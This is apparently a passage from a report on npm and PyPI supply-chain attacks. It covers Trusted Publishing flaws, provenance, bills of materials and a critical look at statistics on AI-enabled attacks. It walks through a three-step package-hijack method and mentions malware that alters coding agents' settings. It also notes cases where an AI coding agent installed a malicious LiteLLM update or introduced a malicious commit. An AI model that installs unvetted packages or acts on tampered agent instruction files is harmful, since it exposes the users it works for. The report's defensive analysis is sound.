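Attackers can use permanent publishing tokens months after stealing them, so registries are trying to get rid of these tokens. In December 2025 npm revoked its oldest kind of token and limited login sessions to two hours, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). Some newer tokens still let automated systems publish without two-factor authentication, which requires a person to provide a second proof of identity. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) says these tokens can no longer be used to make changes to accounts or add maintainers, and that npm plans to end direct publishing with them in January 2027.

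A recent worm shows why permanent tokens are a problem. It began with *keyv* and related packages, then spread to other maintainers' packages, typically through stolen npm tokens. Endor Labs verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages and expected the count to rise (*npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads*).

The main replacement is Trusted Publishing, npm's counterpart to PyPI's Trusted Publishers. The maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow file (which defines an automated job) may publish the package. When that job runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

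But an attacker who controls the job doesn't need to steal a token. The code-generating tool compromised in August 2026 had a job that any GitHub user could start by commenting on a proposed change. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* explains that the job then ran that user's code with permission to request publishing credentials. In October, npm stopped issuing credentials to jobs started by such comments.

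Staged publishing adds a human check before release. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes tokens that can submit a version but not release it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. A thief with only the token could not publish malware, but could still change which existing version people receive by default, perhaps to one with a known security flaw.

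### Proof of origin

Packages released through npm's Trusted Publishing automatically carry provenance, a signed build record. Provenance is most useful as a warning sign when a release lacks it. The malicious Nx versions had none, and neither did most of the packages that the *keyv* worm infected after its first wave. If a package has always had provenance and a new version arrives without it, the clinic firm should block that version until someone has checked it.

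Valid provenance is weak evidence that a package is safe. On June 1, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages through a maintainer's compromised account. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that the attackers put a fake release job on temporary branches (separate copies of the code in the same repository). Red Hat had protected its main branch, but npm accepted a job with the right filename from any branch. The provenance correctly recorded the temporary branch, but nobody checked it.

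*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign, besides the Red Hat case, to a compromised package with valid provenance. Checking only for a valid signature would not have stopped the Red Hat malware, so a company should also compare the repository, branch and job in the provenance record with the ones it expects.

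### The Trusted Publishing flaw

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that let attackers publish other people's packages through Trusted Publishing without stealing anything. Suppose Ines, the maintainer of *paperdate*, sets up Trusted Publishing for her repository but never uses it to release a version. Later she renames her GitHub account, which frees the old name. An attacker could exploit the flaw in three steps:

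1. The attacker registers the old account name and creates a repository with the same name as hers.
2. The attacker adds a job with the filename that Ines gave npm.
3. GitHub correctly confirms that the job comes from the named repository, and npm issues a credential to publish *paperdate*.

GitHub gives each repository a permanent number that is independent of its name, and includes that number in the identity token. npm did not use the number until the first successful release. In The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), Bloom's Golan Myers compared npm to a lock that opened for whoever lived at an address, even after the owner had moved out.

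Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages several hundred per package, so most were far less popular than Axios. Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package, and Myers told Zorz that nobody knows whether criminals had used the attack. Adebayo (2026) reports in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This isn't evidence that the agent nearly installed malware, because "exposed" means only that an attacker could have taken the package over.

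Bloom reported the flaw to GitHub on June 6, and GitHub announced a fix on October 2. A new Trusted Publishing setup now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish. The first release ties the setup to the repository's permanent number.

In Bloom's test, the malicious release had valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. Even a careful user might have accepted the release, because that repository had the same name as the maintainer's old one. Accurate provenance can therefore still mislead people if it identifies the source by a name that someone else can take over.

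### Bills of materials

An SBOM can save hunters and responders a lot of searching, although it doesn't block attacks. If the clinic firm has an SBOM for every release, it can look up Axios 1.14.1 and find the affected products in minutes. The SBOMs would not show that a developer had briefly installed that version on a laptop, so the firm would still need its installation records.

An SBOM of the finished product can also leave out the tools that built it. Trivy ran in LiteLLM's pipeline and stole its publishing credentials, but it was not part of the LiteLLM library. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend a separate "action bill of materials", which lists every outside component and tool in the build pipeline and links each one to the container images it helped build.

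A bill of materials for an AI model should identify the original model, anyone who converted or retrained it, the training data, and the hashes of the weights, chat template and any accompanying code. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, the clinic firm could use the list to check whether its model was derived from that one. But the list can't reveal an unknown backdoor, and few developers can name every document in their training data. For a model that runs on another company's servers, the firm could record little more than the provider and the model's name and version.

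## How common are AI-enabled supply chain attacks?

Nobody has a reliable count of AI-enabled supply chain attacks. Most published figures measure something else, and figures for the same year can differ greatly.

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM looks small or large depending on what is counted. It involved two malicious versions of one package and was part of a single campaign, a series of related attacks by the same group, so it adds little to a count of packages or campaigns. But PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. Reflectiz's *CISO's Expert Guide To AI Supply Chain Attacks* cites an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that TeamPCP's attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations, but names only three confirmed victims. The LiteLLM attack counts as AI-enabled because its target was AI software.

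Public databases and security companies count malicious packages, and a few companies track campaigns. Registries record downloads. Estimates of how many organisations an attack affected come from cloud security companies and surveys. CrowdStrike publishes a growth rate for attacks involving AI, but it isn't limited to supply chain attacks.

### Did malicious packages increase fifteenfold in 2025?

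The largest growth figure comes from *Malicious Packages*, a public collection of reports kept by the industry group OpenSSF. Vanderlee and Carrera cite its data showing that the number of malicious packages identified rose 1,444% from 2024 to 2025, to about 15 times the 2024 number.

Most of the increase came from one campaign whose packages stole nothing from the people who installed them. It exploited tea.xyz, a system that rewards open-source developers with cryptocurrency tokens. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* explains that scripts generated and published huge numbers of npm packages with little or no useful code. Each package contained a file linking it to a crypto wallet, and the packages listed one another as dependencies, which made them look widely used and earned their publishers tokens.

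Amazon's researchers began flagging these packages soon after introducing a new detection rule on October 24, 2025, and had found more than 150,000 by November 12. AWS acknowledges that the packages contain no "overtly malicious code", but argues that they waste the registry's resources, hide useful software and add unnecessary dependencies. These are real harms, but very different from the theft of a cloud key.

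Estimating how much OpenSSF's count would have grown without this campaign requires its total for 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-180925* (2025), an entry for one of the token-farming packages, is dated November 12. If OpenSSF numbers its reports in order, it had at least 180,925 for the year by then. The upper limit comes from earlier and later counts. In May 2026, Suiche (2026), in *Supply-Chain Attacks Cluster*, found about 226,000 reports of malicious npm and PyPI packages from all years. OpenSSF already had more than 15,000 reports when it opened the collection in October 2023 (Brown and Kadouri, 2023). Subtracting those 15,000, the 2024 reports and about 3,700 from early 2026 leaves at most about 195,000 for 2025.

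| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in 2025 | 181,000 | 195,000 |
| Reports in 2024, from the 1,444% rise | 11,700 | 12,600 |
| Reports in 2025 without 150,000 token-farming packages | 31,000 | 45,000 |
| Growth without those packages | About 165% | About 255% |

Excluding the campaign, the count probably still rose, but by a factor of about three instead of 15. That estimate is uncertain because the campaign was so much larger than everything else. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* counts 169,538 packages in what appears to be the same campaign. If OpenSSF's data included all of them, the rest of the count at most doubled and might not have grown at all.

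Some of the remaining growth may also reflect more reporting. OpenSSF accepts bulk and automatic submissions, so one new contributor can raise the total sharply. According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector Security Research*, Amazon had identified 188,538 malicious npm packages by May 2026, nearly nine-tenths of the npm reports that Suiche found. The token-farming campaign makes up about 80% of Amazon's total. The remaining 38,500 or so roughly match the number of all 2025 reports outside the campaign. If Amazon started reporting on a large scale that year, that could explain much of the increase.

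The same count would misleadingly suggest that 2026 is much safer than 2025. By May 13, OpenSSF's numbering for the year had reached only about 3,700, a pace of roughly 10,000 a year. That would be about 95% fewer than in 2025, even though the spring included the attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM and Axios.

### What other package counts show

Two narrower counts give similar growth rates for 2025. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports 7,197 warnings about npm malware, up 69% from 4,268 in 2024. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 malicious packages, up 73%. Both totals are so small that they must exclude nearly all the token-farming packages. About 70% is therefore a better estimate of growth in 2025 than 1,444%, although GitHub and ReversingLabs could have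 missed some of the same attacks.

Sonatype counted far more, with 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025, partly because it defines "malicious" broadly. About 56% of the packages involved "repository abuse", such as token farming and spam links, and 27.5% were in a category for unwanted but often harmless packages, including empty ones. Only 3.9% stole secrets such as passwords and keys. That is still about 18,000 packages, more than ReversingLabs found in total, so the broad definition doesn't explain all of the difference.

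Most of the malicious packages Sonatype counted in 2025 seem to have been added in the last three months of the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Open Source Packages Surge 188% Annually* gives Sonatype's running total as 845,204 after the second quarter. Singh, in *Open source malware surges 140% in Q3 2025*, reports another 34,319 in the third. The running total was more than 1.233 million at the end of the year, so Sonatype added about 353,000 in the fourth quarter. The token-farming campaign accounts for less than half of those.

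To estimate how likely a new package is to be malicious, the clinic firm needs the share of examined packages that were malicious, not a growth rate. TechTarget Japan's *npmやPyPIなどで悪性パッケージ約3万1000件 開発端末から秘密鍵を奪う手口* (2026) reports that the security company GMO Flatt Security examined about 19 million package samples from six registries between February and August 2026 and judged about 31,000 malicious, or roughly one in 610. Montaruli and colleagues found a higher rate, about one in 350, among PyPI releases in late 2024. The firm's own risk is probably much lower than either figure because it mostly installs established packages.

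npm has most of the malicious packages by every count. CrowdStrike puts its share at 87% of malicious registry threats in the first half of 2026. ReversingLabs' share for 2025 was 90%, and Sonatype's was over 99%, probably because Sonatype counted so much npm spam. Meanwhile, ReversingLabs' count for PyPI fell 43%, from 1,575 to 891. A company that mostly uses Python would get a misleading impression from the overall rise.

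### Are there more campaigns?

Counting campaigns avoids some of these problems, because 150,000 spam packages from one operation count only once. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* lists six campaigns from June to December 2024, 14 in 2025 and 37 between January and early June 2026. (These add up to 57, but the company gives a total of 59.)

Phoenix Security recorded 346 malicious packages and 14 campaigns in May 2026. One worm produced 226 of the packages, so a package count for that month would mostly reflect a single campaign.

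Where one campaign ends and another begins is partly a matter of judgement. Phoenix Security attributes 19 of the 59 campaigns it counted to TeamPCP and another 14 to the Shai-Hulud family of worms, treating each wave as a separate campaign. Much of the rise could therefore come from a few attackers striking repeatedly. The company also says it may have had limited visibility before 2025.

Even so, an increase from 14 campaigns in a year to 37 in about five months is too large to dismiss. It is better evidence of a real increase than the 1,444% figure, because one spam campaign can't produce it. Google analysts Vanderlee and Carrera reached a similar conclusion from their own investigations, reporting "high confidence" that very large open-source campaigns expanded significantly in 2025 and early 2026.

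### Downloads, victims and losses

Download figures usually describe a package's normal popularity. SANS notes that the 18 packages in the September 2025 attack on *debug*, *chalk* and related software had 2.6 billion weekly downloads. Attackers controlled them for about two hours. At an even rate, the packages would have been downloaded about 31 million times in that period, but as with Axios, the number of infected machines was probably far lower.

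Attackers can also manipulate download counts. Sonatype describes the Glassworm campaign, in which attackers published malicious editor extensions and inflated their download counts so that more developers would find them. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* mentions a malicious Hugging Face repository with 244,000 downloads. Nobody can determine the number of victims from that figure without knowing who or what downloaded the repository.

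Wiz found that the *debug* and *chalk* attack affected about one in ten cloud environments, which is the best estimate of how many organisations one attack reached. "Affected" probably means that the malicious code was present, not that the attackers stole anything. The two packages are among the most popular in the world, so the figure would greatly overstate the reach of a typical malicious package.

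Surveys give higher figures because their questions are broader. In research cited by Synopsys' *Software supply chain security report*, 59% of respondents had experienced a software supply chain "attack or exploit". That wording can include the exploitation of accidental flaws in legitimate software, which Synopsys calls the largest cause of supply chain attacks. TechRadar's *Software supply chain attacks pose huge dangers* reports a survey in which 65% of organisations had faced a supply chain attack in the past year. Organisations can face an attack without suffering a loss, and they may interpret the question differently.

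SANS also writes, without citing a source, on a page advertising a training course that supply chain attacks doubled in 2025 and now account for roughly 30% of all breaches. The page describes attackers abusing "trusted vendor relationships", so the figure may include many breaches that involved no tampered software.

The number of packages or victims is a poor guide to financial harm. Reflectiz describes a 2024 attack on a popular library for the Solana cryptocurrency network, in which malicious versions were available for five hours and the thieves took about $160,000 to $190,000. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a North Korean group that tampered with one company's software to rob a single customer of cryptocurrency worth about $1.4 billion. They consider such attacks on vendors' own code rare, but a count of malicious packages would leave this theft out.

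### Where the 156% claim came from

Reflectiz, which sells security monitoring for websites, opens its guide by claiming that "AI-enabled supply chain attacks jumped 156% last year". Later in the guide, it gives the same percentage as the increase in malicious package uploads and credits Sonatype.

The 156% figure in Sonatype's *10th Annual State of the Software Supply Chain* (2024) covers all malicious packages, whether or not AI played a part. Sonatype mentions AI and spam as reasons for the growth in package downloads. Reflectiz seems to have added "AI-enabled" itself.

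The 156% is probably growth in the running total of malicious packages found, not growth in attacks per year. Sonatype (2024) announced it as an increase in malicious packages "reaching more than 704,102 identified since 2019". If that total grew 156% in a year, it rose by about 429,000 from about 275,000, which agrees with Sonatype's statement that it found more than 400,000 new packages after November 2023. A running total rises even in a year when attackers publish fewer packages than before.

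(Another version of the numbers doesn't quite fit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Sonatype Reports 156% Increase in OSS Malicious Packages* says Sonatype found 512,847 of the packages after November 2023. That would leave about 191,000 from earlier years, so the running total would have grown 268%.)

Many of the packages were also fairly harmless. Sonatype put 46.4% in its "potentially unwanted" category, which includes political protests, and called them "mostly innocent in practice". Another 12.7% were placeholders that registries put up after removing malware. Sonatype rated about 65,000 of the new packages, less than a sixth, at least 7 on a ten-point severity scale.

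The figure is also old. Sonatype's data ended in August 2024, but Reflectiz still described the rise as "last year" after updating its guide in August 2026. Some attacks also became less common over a similar period. According to ISACA's *The 2025 Software Supply Chain Security Report*, ReversingLabs found that simple malicious packages with misspelled names fell by more than 70% from 2023 to 2024.

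### What CrowdStrike's 89% counts

CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in "AI-enabled adversary activity" during 2025, but this figure combines attacks that used AI with attacks on AI systems, and it isn't limited to supply chains. CrowdStrike doesn't explain whether "activity" means attackers, intrusions or individual actions. It also gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 100 to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900.

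CrowdStrike found that intrusions overall rose only about 4% in the year to June 2026, after rising 27% the year before. The periods don't match exactly, but if both figures are roughly right, attackers are mostly adding AI to intrusions they would have attempted anyway. AI has not yet produced a similar surge in intrusions overall.

CrowdStrike began counting automated attacks this year. If it didn't recount the previous year to include them, the change may account for some or all of the 4% rise. CrowdStrike interprets the slower growth as a sign that attackers are investing in more complex campaigns, and says it doesn't mean lower risk. That could be true, but the figure is also consistent with a threat that has stopped growing.

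CrowdStrike's analysts have also had more reason to look for AI since 2024 and may have become better at recognising it, which could account for part of the 89%. Attackers' use of AI has almost certainly increased, because so many other people have started using it, but the clinic firm can't use the figure to work out how much more often anyone will attack its packages.

### Why counts can be too low or too high

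Every count leaves out undiscovered attacks. Rubrik Zero Labs reports finding several kinds of malware still active in customers' systems after the malware had evaded email security, firewalls and protection on individual machines. One was WAVESHAPER.V2, the remote-control program that Google identified in the Axios attack. Rubrik sells products that inspect stored data, so it benefits from showing that other defences fail, but undetected infections are plausible.

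Late discoveries can also put an attack in the wrong year. The tampering with *typo-crypto* dates from March 2025, but AWS lists its public database number as MAL-2026-3400, so anyone counting attacks by those numbers would count it in 2026.

Better detection can make a problem appear to grow suddenly. Amazon's new detection rule identified more than 150,000 token-farming packages within weeks. Sonatype had reported 15,000 from the same scheme in April 2024. Earlier counts for the 2025 campaign were about 80,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*. Some packages may have been on npm for months before anyone counted them.

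Adding counts from different databases makes the total too high because the databases share reports. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that more than half of the new npm reports reaching OpenSSF each month had originally come from GitHub. GitHub now imports OpenSSF's other reports, so its own total could rise sharply even if the number of attacks did not. OpenSSF also withdraws reports that turn out to be wrong, so older totals may still include them.

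Companies may count package names, individual versions or "components", so their totals for the same attack can differ. Sonatype's *A History of Software Supply Chain Attacks* counts 2,225 component versions for a Shai-Hulud worm in August 2026. This seems to be the worm that began with *keyv*, for which Reflectiz cites a count of at least 868 packages.

Most of these organisations sell security products and benefit when the threat looks large. Their definitions are therefore worth checking, but we shouldn't assume that they exaggerate everything. ReversingLabs reported the decline on PyPI and the fall in misspelled packages, neither of which helps sell its products. Reflectiz's use of the 156% figure is a clearer case of marketing, because the underlying data don't support its headline.

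### What share of attacks involves AI?

Nobody can give a useful estimate of the percentage of supply chain attacks in which attackers used AI. AI-written code is hard to recognise, and public databases often contain little detail about each piece of malware. Suiche's analysis, written by an AI agent, searched about 226,000 reports for words describing common kinds of attack. It found about 1,600 matches, so fewer than 1% of the reports matched. The analysis concludes that a handful of patterns cover the whole field, but the low match rate more likely means that most reports don't describe how the malware works.

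The true share of supply chain attacks that are AI-enabled could already be high. But if "AI-enabled" included every attacker who asked a model to fix a script, the percentage would be a poor measure of how dangerous the attacks were. A better count would separate minor help from cases where AI chose targets or carried out steps by itself. Brown and Kadouri note that OpenSSF's report format allows extra classification data, so investigators could record what AI did and how they know.

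Phoenix Security provides the closest thing to an estimate of how often attacks target AI. It found that at least 14 of the 59 campaigns it tracked, or 24%, involved tools for AI agents, such as MCP servers and the instruction files that coding agents read. The figure includes both attacks on these tools and attacks that use them to run malicious code. In some of the latter, an ordinary package infected the machine first, then changed the coding agent's settings so that the malware would run again. The figure may not include attacks on other AI software, such as libraries that connect to models. About a quarter is a reasonable estimate for the prominent campaigns that a security company tracks, but probably not for malicious packages in general, most of which are spam or simple malware.

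Phoenix Security also scanned 42,480 add-ons for AI agents and flagged 15.6% as unhealthy or risky, compared with 6.9% of editor extensions. A flagged add-on isn't necessarily malicious, because the most common warning was for running system commands, which many useful add-ons need to do. In a closer scan, the company gave a critical warning to an add-on in a project with 97,000 GitHub stars. It takes this as evidence that popularity doesn't guarantee safety, but a false alarm seems at least as likely.

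Downloaded models account for few of the known criminal attacks. Sonatype found that many of the malicious repositories on Hugging Face looked like security research or demonstrations, and some included explicit warnings that they were unsafe.

Cases in which AI brought malicious code into a project are the rarest in the public record. The clearest examples are the PromptMink commit and the malicious LiteLLM update that Claude Code installed. AWS describes slopsquatting as an "emerging" technique and gives no number of attacks. There are too few confirmed cases to calculate a percentage. The true number is probably higher, because an investigator who finds a malicious package may never learn whether a person or an agent chose it.
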